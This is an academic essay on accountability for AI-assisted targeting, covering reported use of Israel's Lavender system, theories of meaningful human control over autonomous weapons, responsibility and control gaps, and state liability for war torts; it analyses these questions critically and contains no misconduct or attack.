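After the Patriot shootdowns, the crews could tell investigators that they had fired because their screens showed a missile coming towards them. An officer who approves a name from a computer-generated list of suspected militants may be able to say much less about why that person was targeted. Israeli intelligence officers have described approving names this way in Gaza with Lavender, a system that reportedly rates people by how likely they are to be militants.

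Lavender is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. Such systems give people information or recommendations and leave the decision to them. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, makes this distinction, and so does +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*. Lavender is still relevant to the debate because many people hope that if a human approves every attack, someone will always be able to explain it. In every account of Lavender, humans approved the attacks. If they could not say why a particular man was a target, banning autonomous weapons would not be enough to secure an explanation.

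### What the officers reported

The main source is *Lavender*, an investigation that the journalist Yuval Abraham published on 3 April 2024 in +972 Magazine and Local Call. He interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. They said that in earlier wars the army had bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and only after officers had built a case against each one. In this war, they said, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, which made far too many targets for officers to build a case against each.

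According to the officers, Lavender worked as follows.

1. The army gave the software data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and the software learned which features they had in common.
2. It searched for those features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, suggests features for a machine of this kind, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.
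3. It gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100.
4. The army chose a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target.

At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that the number depended on the threshold, and that the army lowered the threshold on days when it ran out of targets.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the evidence behind them. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, checking only that the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks.

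Four of the six officers confirmed the figure of 37,000, but the figure of 20 seconds is one officer's estimate of his own work. All six are anonymous, and Fortune (2024), which repeated the officers' claims, said it could not verify them.

### The Israeli military's description

The military denied most of this in a statement that the Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). A longer explanation, IDF (2024), describes the procedures that analysts and commanders must follow. The military updated the explanation in October 2026 without withdrawing the denial.

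| Question | Abraham's sources | The Israeli military |
|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | Software that rates almost everyone in Gaza as a possible militant | A database that cross-references existing intelligence |
| What does inclusion mean? | A high enough rating makes someone a potential target | It is never enough on its own to make someone a target |
| How often is it wrong? | About 10% of the time in a sample | No figure given |
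| Who checks a name? | An officer, for about 20 seconds | An analyst, who examines the evidence independently, and then an authorised intelligence officer |
| How does the army limit civilian deaths? | In the early weeks, a fixed limit of 15 or 20 for each junior militant | A commander assesses each strike separately |

The officers say that the army itself authorised the shortcut, which contradicts the military's account. Without that claim, both sides could be telling the truth about the shortcut, because the military mostly describes what its rules require and the officers may have ignored them. The accounts also conflict directly over the ratings. The military's statement to the Guardian denied that it uses AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist, but a rating from 1 to 100 seems to be such a prediction.

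### What later reports have added

The evidence favours the officers' account of the ratings. Three people familiar with the army's systems told the Washington Post that Lavender scored people by how likely they were to be militants, according to the Jerusalem Post. Abraham also obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described ranking people by their resemblance to known militants and choosing a threshold. This is much the same method, though the lecturer did not name Lavender and stressed that people make the final decisions.

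It is less clear how carefully officers checked the names. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four Israeli digital tools used faulty data and rough approximations. But the accompanying summary, *Gaza*, said it was not possible to document when and where the army used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence.

Sylvia (2025) made a similar concession, because the army had not let outsiders examine its systems, but still concluded that the army was using AI to expand and speed up its targeting rather than to refine it. The army told the Washington Post, in a report carried by NZ Herald, that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) notes that the 10% error rate comes from sources describing an internal assessment, not from an independent audit.

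In 2026 the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak published a paper concluding that the use of Lavender systematically violated the laws of war. In an interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), they acknowledge that they rely on journalists with anonymous sources, but say that the systems described are technically plausible and would explain the destruction in Gaza. This is reasonable, but other inferences in the interview are weaker. Woodcock cites the arms company Elbit Systems' figure of 850,000 potential targets detected by the end of 2025, and takes this to suggest that the army had targeted about half or more of Gaza's people and infrastructure. But a potential target can be detected without anyone deciding to attack it, and the count may include the same person or vehicle many times.

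The army probably rated people by algorithm, but it is uncertain how often an officer approved a name in 20 seconds. The problem of answerability arises whenever an officer approves a name in the way B. described, no matter how often this happened.

### A hypothetical approval

Suppose the threshold is 80, and an officer receives the name of a man with a rating of 83. The officer plays a recording from the man's phone, hears a male voice and approves the name. That night a bomb destroys the man's house and kills him, his wife and their three children. It turns out he drove an ambulance and had been using a phone that once belonged to his cousin, a Hamas fighter.

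The officer had formal control, since he could have rejected the name. He is also accountable if a military court can try him, though a trial may be unlikely. A later +972 investigation reportedly found that by August 2026 the army had examined only about 150 cases out of tens of thousands of attacks, and that no senior officer had faced trial. This account of the investigation comes from a strongly partisan article by the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber, *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale getirdi*.

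An investigator or the dead man's sister might ask the officer why the man was a target. To justify the attack under the law of armed conflict, someone would have to provide at least the following.

- The person's status: evidence that he belonged to an organised armed group or was taking a direct part in the fighting.
- The expected civilian harm: an estimate of how many civilians the strike would kill or injure, and a reason to think this was not excessive compared with the military advantage of killing him.
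- The precautions: what the attackers did to verify the target and to spare civilians, for example in choosing the weapon and the time.

The Israeli military's published procedures cover all three. The officer can say very little about any of them.

The officer can say nothing about the man's status except that the software gave him a score of 83. If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, the law requires an attacker to treat him as one. The officer can't say whether there was doubt, because he never saw the evidence.

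To answer the question about civilian harm, the officer would have to say how many people he expected to be at home and why killing one junior fighter was worth their lives. Pointing out that four other people died and the limit was 15 wouldn't explain either, because the limit was only the maximum number of such deaths the army would accept.

As a precaution, he checked whether the voice was a man's. This would have revealed that the cousin had given his phone to a woman. According to B., however, the most common mistake was that a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man, and the check could not catch this.

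Arguably, no single person needs to know everything, as long as someone has looked at the evidence. The Israeli military separates the people who identify targets from the commanders who decide to strike them, and a commander may reasonably take an analyst's word that a man is a fighter, just as a judge may take a doctor's word about an injury. Between them, the analyst, the commander and the pilot might be able to give the sister a full answer. But if the commander relied on the officer and the officer relied on the rating, she could question the whole chain of command without learning why anyone thought her brother was a fighter.

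The officer is still answerable. He has a duty to explain himself, and he can do so intelligibly by saying that his superiors told him to approve any man on the list. In Gardner's terms, he can account for himself, even if his account is not acceptable. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that people are still entitled to an answer even if no one can reconstruct how the machine reached its result. There are enough people to question about the ambulance driver, but the officer who approved his name did not know enough to answer well.

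### Whether a good test record is a reason

The officer might insist that he had a good reason, because the army had tested Lavender and found it right nine times out of ten. People often rely on instruments they don't understand, and a doctor can prescribe a drug because of a blood test without knowing the chemistry. B. defended Lavender in this way. He said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that everyone there, himself included, had lost people on 7 October.

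A rating that gives someone a 90% chance of being a militant is evidence about that person. If tired and grieving analysts would have been wrong 20% of the time, ignoring the software would have put more civilians on the list. So an officer who relies on a rating does have a reason of his own, which is that the rating is reliable, and we can ask whether it was.

The sample was probably large enough, since with 300 names the sampling error on the 90% figure would be only about three percentage points either way. A bigger problem is that the test may not have measured whether people were lawful targets. Abraham first describes it as checking whether they were affiliated with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's police and civil defence, so a police officer could count as a correct result without being a lawful target. One source said that the data used to train Lavender included employees of Hamas's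 Internal Security Ministry whom he did not consider militants.

The test result also applied to a particular threshold, and lowering the threshold adds people who look less like known militants. At some point the list must become less accurate. If the two armed groups had 30,000 members in total, for example, at most 81% of a list of 37,000 names could be correct, even if it included every member.

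Even at the original threshold, 90% would be an average. Suppose three-quarters of the names have high ratings and 97% of those are correct, while the rest only just pass and 70% of them are correct. The list is then about 90% accurate, but the ambulance driver, who scored 83, belongs to the second group. The officer would be wrong to cite 90% for him, and could have known this if the army had reported accuracy by rating.

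Checking who was using the phone might have taken the officer an hour, and a mistake could kill a family. For the same reason, a doctor would repeat a surprising blood test before operating. Even if Lavender was right about the man, the officer could not tell from that how many people were in the house with him.

The officer's defence fails under the military's own rules, which state that its tools can't be the only basis for choosing a target, "regardless of how accurate they are". An officer who followed these rules could mention the test record, but he would also need to say what he found in his own check on the man.

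The test record is a better excuse for the officer than a justification for the strike. He may be less to blame if his superiors told him that the list was reliable and ordered him to treat it as settled, especially since soldiers tend to trust systems that their superiors vouch for. But then those superiors are the ones to ask the sister's question. Someone had weeks, rather than seconds, to decide that one error in ten was acceptable, that the list could include junior members, and that checking a voice was enough, and presumably had reasons for these decisions.

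### Explanations, logs and reasons

One remedy for the officer seeing only a number is to show him more through explainable AI, a set of methods for making a system's outputs understandable, for instance by showing which features contributed most to a rating. Another is to log what the system recommended and what each person did with it. Both would help, but neither an explanation of the output nor a log is the same as a person's reason for acting.

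An explanation of the rating might show that 40 of the man's 83 points came from his phone's history and 25 from a WhatsApp group. Both could have contributed to his rating even if he was not a fighter, since a fighter's relative could easily have the same features. The explanation would be most useful before the strike, because an officer who saw that the rating depended on a phone would know to find out who was using it. In 20 seconds, the officer would have time to read the explanation but not to find out who was using the phone.

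A log might show that the officer opened the file at 02:14:05 and approved it at 02:14:25. We would then know who approved the file, and that he can't have examined the evidence in those 20 seconds. Such records would be very useful to a court, and could settle much of the dispute between Abraham's sources and the Israeli military, if the army kept them and let an independent investigator read them. But the log doesn't contain the officer's reasons, so it would help the sister mainly by identifying the person she needs to ask.

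The officer's own reason for approving a name is whatever he believed justified it. An intercepted call might have indicated that the man was arranging a rocket launch, or the officer might only have had forty more names to review before morning. An explanation of the system's rating would include neither reason, and the log would record the same keystroke in both cases.

Baum and colleagues write about AI agents that handle tasks such as office correspondence, but their proposal also applies to weapons. They propose that the person in charge tell the system in advance which considerations matter and when to refer a case to a human. She should express these instructions as reasons that can compete and have exceptions, rather than as a fixed list of rules or a score to maximise. Afterwards, she should be able to read what the system did in the same terms, in records that are few and short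 enough for her to use.

A targeting system built this way might report that one intercepted call suggests the man stored weapons, but that his phone recently changed hands and he works for the ambulance service. The officer could check these claims, weigh them, and adopt or reject them as his own reasons, which would be much better than receiving only a score such as 83.

However, the reasons on the screen must be the ones that actually produced the recommendation, not a plausible story added afterwards. Baum and colleagues think this is possible for a system whose outputs respond to reasons in a suitably robust way, but they leave open whether current designs meet their requirements. If no design can, they say, people should put off using such systems for high-risk work. Lavender, as Abraham's sources describe it, would fail these requirements because it looked for resemblance to known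 militants, which is not in itself a reason to kill someone.

A good explanation also does not give the officer more control or time. It can even make his moral position worse, because if he approves the name when the screen shows that the phone has changed hands, he can no longer claim he didn't know. This may be welcome, since it would make officers more careful. But if the army still expects dozens of approvals a day, the explanation may just leave him blamed for a pace his commanders set.

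Baum and colleagues also argue that whoever sets such a system's terms must answer for harm within her role even if she did nothing wrong, because she had the chance to take precautions beforehand. Whether she is to blame is a later question. For Lavender, the person who must answer would be whoever chose the threshold and approved the 20-second check, which seems the right place to start. But their account covers only a single person supervising one or more systems, and excludes cases where several people share oversight or an institution is in charge. An army's targeting process has both features, so we would still need a rule about which commander has to answer to the sister.

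They also warn that documentation can turn into "oversight theatre". If the army required officers to type a reason for every approval, many would soon paste in the same sentence. The army could test whether the checks are real by adding the names of known civilians to the list, with safeguards against an actual strike, and counting how many the officers reject. An officer whose only check is to listen for a man's voice would approve all the male civilians added to the list.

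Proper checks would take time, though perhaps not an impossible amount. At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours, so a hundred analysts could finish in just over two hours. At an hour each, they would need 37 days, working ten hours a day. An army might say that it can't spare the analysts in the middle of a war. One of Abraham's sources made roughly this argument. He said that there was no time to build a case against every junior militant and that he was willing to accept the mistakes. His position is clear, but it only tells the sister why nobody found out whether her brother was a fighter.

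## Meaningful human control as a single remedy for missing responsibility

The officers who described Lavender said that humans approved every attack, yet an officer who spent 20 seconds on a name could hardly have explained why that man was a target. Having a human somewhere in the process is therefore not enough. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* makes the same point about people who supervise systems that work far faster, and on a far larger scale, than they can. This is why people call for "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase to the debate in 2013, and it was a major theme when states met in Geneva the next year.

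Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, attribute some of the success of "meaningful human control" to its "constructive ambiguity", which helps governments with different positions talk to each other. It is less useful to a commander who wants to know whether she may launch a particular weapon. The ambiguity also makes it easy to assume that meaningful control will restore whatever responsibility was missing.

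### The jobs the phrase has to do

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, asked what "meaningful human control" would add to the existing laws of war, and found three concerns behind the phrase. The first is accountability. If a normally lawful weapon malfunctions and hits the wrong target, perhaps no human will have to answer for it. The second is moral responsibility. Weighing civilian deaths against a military advantage is a moral judgement, and some people think humans should make it even if a machine could do so lawfully. The third is controllability. Armies rarely want weapons they can't control, but an army that fears falling behind its rivals may accept more risk, and a single failure could cause an autonomous weapon to attack many wrong targets.

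Their own definition has three parts.

- The people using the weapon make informed, conscious decisions about its use.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful.
- The designers have made and tested the weapon so that people can control it effectively, and the users have proper training.

This standard is less demanding than it may sound. Horowitz and Scharre think that a fighter pilot who fires at an enemy plane beyond visual range has meaningful control, even though he may have only seconds to decide and relies entirely on information from sensors and computers.

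Amoroso and Tamburrini also give human control three functions. It should prevent unlawful harm by acting as a fail-safe when the machine goes wrong, help to secure accountability, and ensure that a moral agent, rather than a machine, makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. They distinguish five levels of control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
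2. A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a human must approve the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a human watches and can abort.
5. A program selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after launch.

They would require one of the first two levels by default. States could agree on exceptions, such as level 3 for targets that planners have already mapped, or level 4 for a system like Iron Dome that defends a populated place against rockets. They consider level 5 incompatible with meaningful human control.

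An arrangement may serve some of these functions but not others. If pilots recognise enemy vehicles less accurately than a machine does, letting the pilots choose the targets keeps a moral agent in the decision but may kill more civilians. An officer who approves every target in five seconds gives a court someone to question, but he is a poor fail-safe. So one has to specify what the control is for before judging whether a weapon is under meaningful human control.

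The answer also affects whether requiring meaningful human control adds anything to the law. Horowitz and Scharre distinguish people who see such control as a way to ensure that weapons comply with existing law from "maximalists", who would forbid a weapon that lacked it even if the weapon complied perfectly. Only a maximalist can make full sense of the demand that a moral agent take part in the decision, because that demand would remain even if machines always complied with the law.

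### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most detailed philosophical account. It begins with a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action only if they have "guidance control" over it. This requires that the process behind the action can respond to reasons and that it is the person's own. A man with agoraphobia who sees someone hurt in the street but can't make himself go out to help fails the first condition. Someone who acts on ideas he was brainwashed into holding fails the second.

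Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process by which people act, and adapt the two conditions accordingly.

The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It must do so reliably, including in situations that could have arisen but didn't. For example, a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from huskies succeeded only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have called a husky in snow a wolf. A weapon could likewise have an excellent test record while responding to the wrong thing.

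The second condition, tracing, requires that the system's behaviour can be traced back to at least one person who helped to design or use it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. She must also understand that others may have legitimate moral reactions to her because of what the system does. The idea comes from cases of indirect blame like the drunken captain's.

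Neither condition requires someone to press a button just before each attack, which the philosopher Peter Asaro has demanded. Roorda thinks it is enough for commanders to follow NATO's procedures for planning attacks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people can control an attack from a distance, but they doubt that today's commanders understand the weapons well enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider first, which is a lot to ask of someone who is also running a battle. The list includes the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that place, whether anyone could shut it down at once, and whether the enemy could take it over.

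A system can satisfy both conditions and still do wrong. If a commander uses a weapon for an unlawful attack, knowing that it can't distinguish civilians from soldiers, the weapon responds to her reasons, though they are bad, and she understands it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that this is meaningful human control. That seems the right result for responsibility, since she is plainly to blame. But it means that control in their sense cannot be the fail-safe Amoroso and Tamburrini wanted.

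### A loitering munition with a fixed area and time limit

A loitering munition is an explosive drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. A commander might send one over 20 square kilometres of farmland where the enemy is moving anti-aircraft launchers. It would attack the first vehicle it classified as a launcher. If it found none within 30 minutes, it would come down unexploded in an empty field. Nobody could contact it after takeoff, so it would operate at level 5.

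The time limit greatly affects the risk of a wrongful attack. Suppose a farm lorry that looks like a launcher enters the area once every ten hours on average, and the munition misclassifies one such lorry in five. In 30 minutes we should expect 0.05 lorries and 0.01 mistakes, which means about a 1% chance of a wrongful attack. If the munition could circle for six hours without finding a launcher, we should expect 0.12 mistakes, and the chance would rise to about 11%.

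The munition's tracking is poor if we consider the munition alone. The commander wants to destroy launchers that threaten her aircraft, but not to kill children or soldiers who have surrendered. The munition responds to the shape of a vehicle. If the launcher drove away, the munition would not attack, which is what she wants. But it would attack a launcher whose crew had raised a white flag, or one with children standing next to it.

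However, tracking applies to the whole arrangement of people, machines and rules. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that can't cope with cyclists may still be under meaningful control if it has its own lane. The commander similarly avoids most of the situations in which the munition's crude criterion would matter by choosing empty farmland and a short flight. The munition might therefore satisfy the condition there but not over a market town. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set no exact threshold for how reliable tracking has to be, but they deny that a robot starting attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment would be under meaningful control.

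The case is more difficult if the farmland doesn't stay empty. Ten minutes after the launch, a column of refugees turns off the main road into the area. The commander now has an excellent reason to call off the attack, but neither she nor the munition can act on it. For the next 20 minutes the arrangement fails to track her reasons, and the time limit only keeps that failure short.

Tracing depends on who knows what. Perhaps the manufacturer's engineers know that the munition confuses lorries carrying irrigation pipes with launchers, but assume the army will allow for this. The commander accepts that she must answer for whatever it hits, but she has had only one afternoon of training and believes the munition is almost never wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case much like this and say it arguably involves a responsibility gap, because no one person has both the knowledge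 and the sense of responsibility.

When tracing fails, the army has distributed its knowledge badly and should fix this before launching anything. But it does not seem to follow that no one is to blame if the munition kills a farmer. Whoever decided that one afternoon was enough, or left the pipes out of the manual, may be indirectly to blame. If no one is, the death was an accident.

### Whether control secures responsibility by definition

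As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state the principle, humans should remain in control of lethal decisions "and thus morally responsible for" them. The word "thus" needs a premise linking control to responsibility. Defining meaningful control as whatever control responsibility requires would supply one, but then anyone who doubted that the commander was responsible for the munition would also doubt that her control was meaningful. The definition would not help anyone decide whether a particular form of control was sufficient.

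Their best answer is that they describe tracking and tracing in terms that can be checked before anything goes wrong. Engineers can test what the munition responds to, and an examiner can test what the commander knows about it. The claim that someone will be responsible if the conditions hold is therefore substantive and could turn out to be false. The conditions also have independent support, since Fischer and Ravizza developed their theory for everyday actions, not weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven claim only that the conditions are necessary for meaningful control, not that they guarantee it.

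This answer mostly works, but the wording of the second condition still involves responsibility. It requires the commander to understand that others may have legitimate moral reactions to her. She can understand this only if it is true, so the condition presupposes that others could legitimately blame her, which is part of what it was supposed to help establish. We can avoid this circularity by reading the condition as being about her role. Army regulations might tell her in advance that she must account for everything the munition does, whether or not she will deserve blame for it. An examiner could check that she knows this, but the rule would make her answerable, not blameworthy.

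If we read the conditions this way, control no longer secures responsibility by definition. If "responsibility" means blame, the claim that it does is false, since a munition that satisfies both conditions may still hit a farmhouse because of a flaw no one could have found. Tracing does ensure that there is a person who would have been to blame if she had been careless. That is still worth having, and it fits the weaker version of Sparrow's requirement.

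### Checking the four gaps

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) criticises people who treat the responsibility gap as one problem with one technical or legal solution. Its four gaps correspond roughly to distinctions drawn earlier.

| Gap | What is missing | Closest notion |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom it is legitimate to blame | Responsibility |
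| Moral accountability | People's ability to understand what they did and explain it to each other | Answerability |
| Public accountability | An explanation by public officials to a forum that can judge them | Accountability and answerability |
| Active responsibility | Enough awareness, ability and motivation to prevent harm | Role responsibility |

They propose tracking and tracing to address all four, though they say the proposal still needs to be developed in future work. We can test it by supposing that the munition hits a lorry carrying pipes and kills the driver.

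Tracing helps with culpability by removing bad excuses. If the army has taught the commander about the pipes, she can't plead ignorance after launching the munition during the irrigation season. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci expect this to make blame fairer, avoiding both scapegoating and impunity. Tracking helps by widening the search for who is culpable. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, the legal process used a narrow notion of control and focused on the operator on board. A map of everyone whose reasons shaped the car's behaviour would also include the company and the regulators.

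But an army could misuse the tracing condition by giving the commander a two-hour briefing and then blaming her for everything, which would make her a moral crumple zone. The 2021 version of the condition partly guards against this by also requiring that she be able to do what her role demands. For example, she would need the authority to refuse a launch and time to check the roads. If she had both and took proper care, the driver's death was an accident and there is no responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that some harms will leave no one culpable, and that we should not pursue culpability at all costs.

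The second gap concerns explanations. A doctor who uses an opaque program may be unable to tell a patient why she made a diagnosis. Tracing requires that someone understand how the munition works and her own part in the decision. So the commander could tell the driver's brother why she launched it and chose that area, and that it sometimes mistakes pipes for missile tubes. This is much more than the officer with the list of names could have said. But she might still be unable to say why it attacked this lorry and ignored a similar one an hour earlier. Even when she can explain, the army may forbid her to speak, or the brother may never find out who she is.

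The two conditions help least with public accountability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that software shifts power from officials whom citizens can question to programmers and data analysts, many of whom work for private firms that keep their methods secret. They say tracing requires public officials to understand both the system and their duty to respond to the public. If the defence ministry met this requirement, a parliamentary committee would get better answers from it. But the relation between people and their machine does not create such a forum. A minister can understand the munition perfectly in a country whose parliament has no power to summon him.

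Even if we defined meaningful human control to include the forum, someone would still have to set up the courts, committees and sanctions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do say that meaningful control requires suitable social and legal rules, which could support such a definition. Meaningful human control would then close the gap, but only because it included the courts. The broader definition might even make it easier for a government to announce that it had achieved meaningful human control after buying better software.

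The two conditions are most useful for active responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of soldiers who know they must use a new weapon lawfully but break the law because they lack technical training or can't resist pressure from their superiors. Tracing requires training, practice and a clear assignment of duties. Tracking might also lead engineers to ask early on whether farmers drive through the places where armies will use the weapon. Pressure from superiors is harder to remove. A commander who has learned to refuse may still give in to her general unless the army protects officers who refuse.

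### Control gaps instead of responsibility gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, who would replace the concept of responsibility gaps with that of control gaps, use risk to explain how much control a machine should have. A drunk driver exposes others to more risk than is morally acceptable, while a sober driver dazzled by the sun may cause an equally terrible crash even though the risk she imposed was acceptable. A machine has a control gap if it poses more risk than is acceptable for its type, and the standard may be stricter for machines than for people.

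This has the advantage that a control gap can be identified before anyone dies. If the munition confuses pipes with missile tubes too often, it has a control gap when it leaves the factory, even if it never encounters a lorry. Its "enablers", who include designers, manufacturers and regulators, have a duty to ensure that it has the proper level of control. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe four ways of closing such a gap.

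- Moral agency: make the machine able to recognise moral reasons and act on them. No one knows how to do this for a munition.
- Meaningful human control: give operators enough understanding of the machine, and enough influence over it, to prevent mistakes.
- Safety engineering: add barriers that prevent accidents or limit the damage, such as a fuse that will not arm outside the chosen area, or a smaller warhead.
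- Social control: regulate where and how people may use the machine, for instance by keeping it away from built-up areas.

For Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, meaningful human control is one tool among several, and only operators who can still influence the machine have it. A munition that nobody can contact has no such operator, so they would count limits on where and how long it operates as safety engineering or social control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would count the same limits towards meaningful human control. The disagreement is largely about what the term means, but it could cause trouble if two governments signed the same text with different definitions in mind.

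Someone also has to decide what risk is acceptable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise this problem for Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who would tolerate blameless failures of machines, as we do with bridges, provided that the failure rate is as low as technology allows. If engineers set the threshold, they may sincerely conclude that they did all one could expect, while everyone else disagrees. For much the same reason, courts that once relied exclusively on doctors to define medical negligence have been moving away from doing so. The objection also applies to control gaps. A 1% chance of killing a farmer may seem acceptable to the army that wants the launcher destroyed but not to the people who live on the farmland.

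Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also tie control gaps too closely to fault. They hold that any control gap exists because the machine's enablers failed in their duty, and that a blameless accident falls within acceptable risk. But the munition might have a flaw that makes it attack one ambulance in ten and that no reasonable test could have revealed. Their account seems to imply that either the risk was acceptable or somebody was at fault, and neither sounds right. It is more natural to say that there was a serious control gap for which no one was to blame. The army should ground the munitions as soon as it discovers the flaw, even if every engineer behaved impeccably.

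Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, argues that our present concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be replaced by two more precise ones. These are the epistemic responsibility gap, a difficulty in identifying who is to blame, and control misalignment, a failure to distribute control properly.

The *Herald of Free Enterprise* illustrates the first, because several people were at fault but it was hard to say how much each was to blame. In the munition case, there would be an epistemic gap if three units had launched identical drones that morning and the army had lost the records. There might be a control misalignment if the commander had to answer for the munition's choice of targets but only a contractor in another country could change the settings. The army could correct the misalignment by giving the commander authority over the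 settings. But even with better control over each drone, investigators would still need records to find out which unit killed the driver.

### Limits that extend the commander's will

If meaningful control always required the ability to intervene, the munition would not be under meaningful control, however tightly the commander restricted it. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, objects that some accounts of meaningful human control imply that no one may ever use such a system fully autonomously. He argues that people can keep control of autonomous systems, and responsibility for them, if they use them as "will-extending" systems, which his subtitle contrasts with systems that replace human will and control.

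The munition over the farmland seems to extend the commander's will. Before the launch she decides that any launcher in that area during that half-hour should be destroyed, and the munition carries out her decision. We can test this by asking her to list beforehand what the munition should attack and what it should leave alone, then checking its behaviour against her list. If she instead sends it to a town with the instruction to deal with whatever looks hostile, there is no such list, and she has offloaded the decision even if she watches the whole flight on a screen.

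This distinction is helpful because people in the loop may decide nothing, even though they may have decided a great deal by the time they leave it. It also counts against the rule that level 5 is always unacceptable. Amoroso and Tamburrini treat loitering as a strong reason for more human control because it makes a weapon's behaviour less predictable. That is right for a drone that searches a wide area for hours, but less obviously right for one that searches a few fields for 30 minutes. In the second case, the commander may be able to predict the result better than a tired operator could judge it from a blurred picture.

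But the commander's will can change while the munition's instructions stay the same. When the refugees arrive, the munition is carrying out a decision she no longer endorses. The same can happen with an artillery shell in its last seconds of flight, and few people think this makes artillery uncontrolled. It also happens with a landmine that kills a farmer 20 years after the war. Because the mine had a fixed place and trigger, it was in a sense carrying out the will of the soldier who laid it, but after 20 years it hardly reflected what he wanted. The munition is closer to the shell than to the mine, mainly because of its time limit. Limits on time therefore matter at least as much as limits on area, and the right time limit depends on how fast the situation on the ground may change.

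If the munition kills some of the refugees, the commander can't escape blame by saying she couldn't stop it, because she chose a weapon that no one could stop. Whether she is to blame depends on what she had reason to expect. If scouts had told her that thousands of people were fleeing along the main road, half an hour was too long. If the road had been empty for weeks, she may have a good excuse.

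### What a radio link would add

After the lorry driver's death, the army might fit later munitions with a camera and a radio link, so that an operator can watch and abort the attack. This increases human control from level 5 to level 4. If operators notice half of the mistaken attacks in time, the risk over the farmland falls from about 1% to about 0.5%. This lower risk is the most certain benefit, as long as the link works and the operators do not have 30 other munitions to watch.

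The link also gives firmer grounds for blaming the operator. If he sees a farmer at the wheel, has 20 seconds to abort and lets the munition continue, he cannot plead ignorance or lack of control. The link may also help a prosecutor, because the operator may have committed a war crime and his commander may be liable for failing to prevent or punish it, since the operator, unlike the munition, is a subordinate.

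However, a prosecutor can use this evidence only if a court has jurisdiction over the operator and is willing to try him. If he was merely slow, any sanction would probably have to come from military discipline.

The driver's brother may know no more than before. The operator could say what he saw and why he waited, but the army can classify the recording and refuse to name him. To get an explanation, the brother needs a right to ask for one and someone with the power to make the army reply, and an engineer can't build either into a munition.

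## Making states pay without proof of fault

An army could pay the lorry driver's brother even if it won't tell him why its munition attacked. In *War Torts* (2016), the law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed that states should have to pay for the "war torts" that their autonomous weapons cause, even if nobody can show that any person was at fault. A tort is a civil wrong, such as careless driving, for which the injured person can sue for damages. Crootof defines a war tort as a serious violation of the laws of war that makes a state responsible.

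In one of her examples, a naval weapon patrolling a fixed area sinks a cruise ship, although nobody intended this or acted recklessly. Like Sparrow, she thinks it would be unjust to punish anyone for that, but she doesn't conclude that armies must give up the weapons. During the Industrial Revolution, machines injured many people whom nobody had meant to hurt, and tort law changed in response. She thinks international law now needs a similar change.

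### How a claim would work

Suppose an autonomous drone attacks a school bus. To win, the claimants would have to establish three things.

1. The attack was a serious violation of the laws of war.
2. The drone belonged to the state's forces, so that its acts count as the state's. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) argues that military AI raises no unique issues under the law of state responsibility.
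3. The attack caused the deaths or injuries.

Claimants would not have to show that a programmer, manufacturer or commander was careless. The state could defend itself by proving that the victims had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

Crootof gives two main reasons for making liability strict. First, carelessness would be nearly impossible to prove when teams of programmers have written millions of lines of code and none of them knows the whole program. Second, the law often applies strict liability to activities that remain dangerous however careful people are, such as keeping a dangerous animal. Strict liability also suits Bo's view that accountability should cover the whole system of people and machines, since the state pays no matter where in the system the error began.

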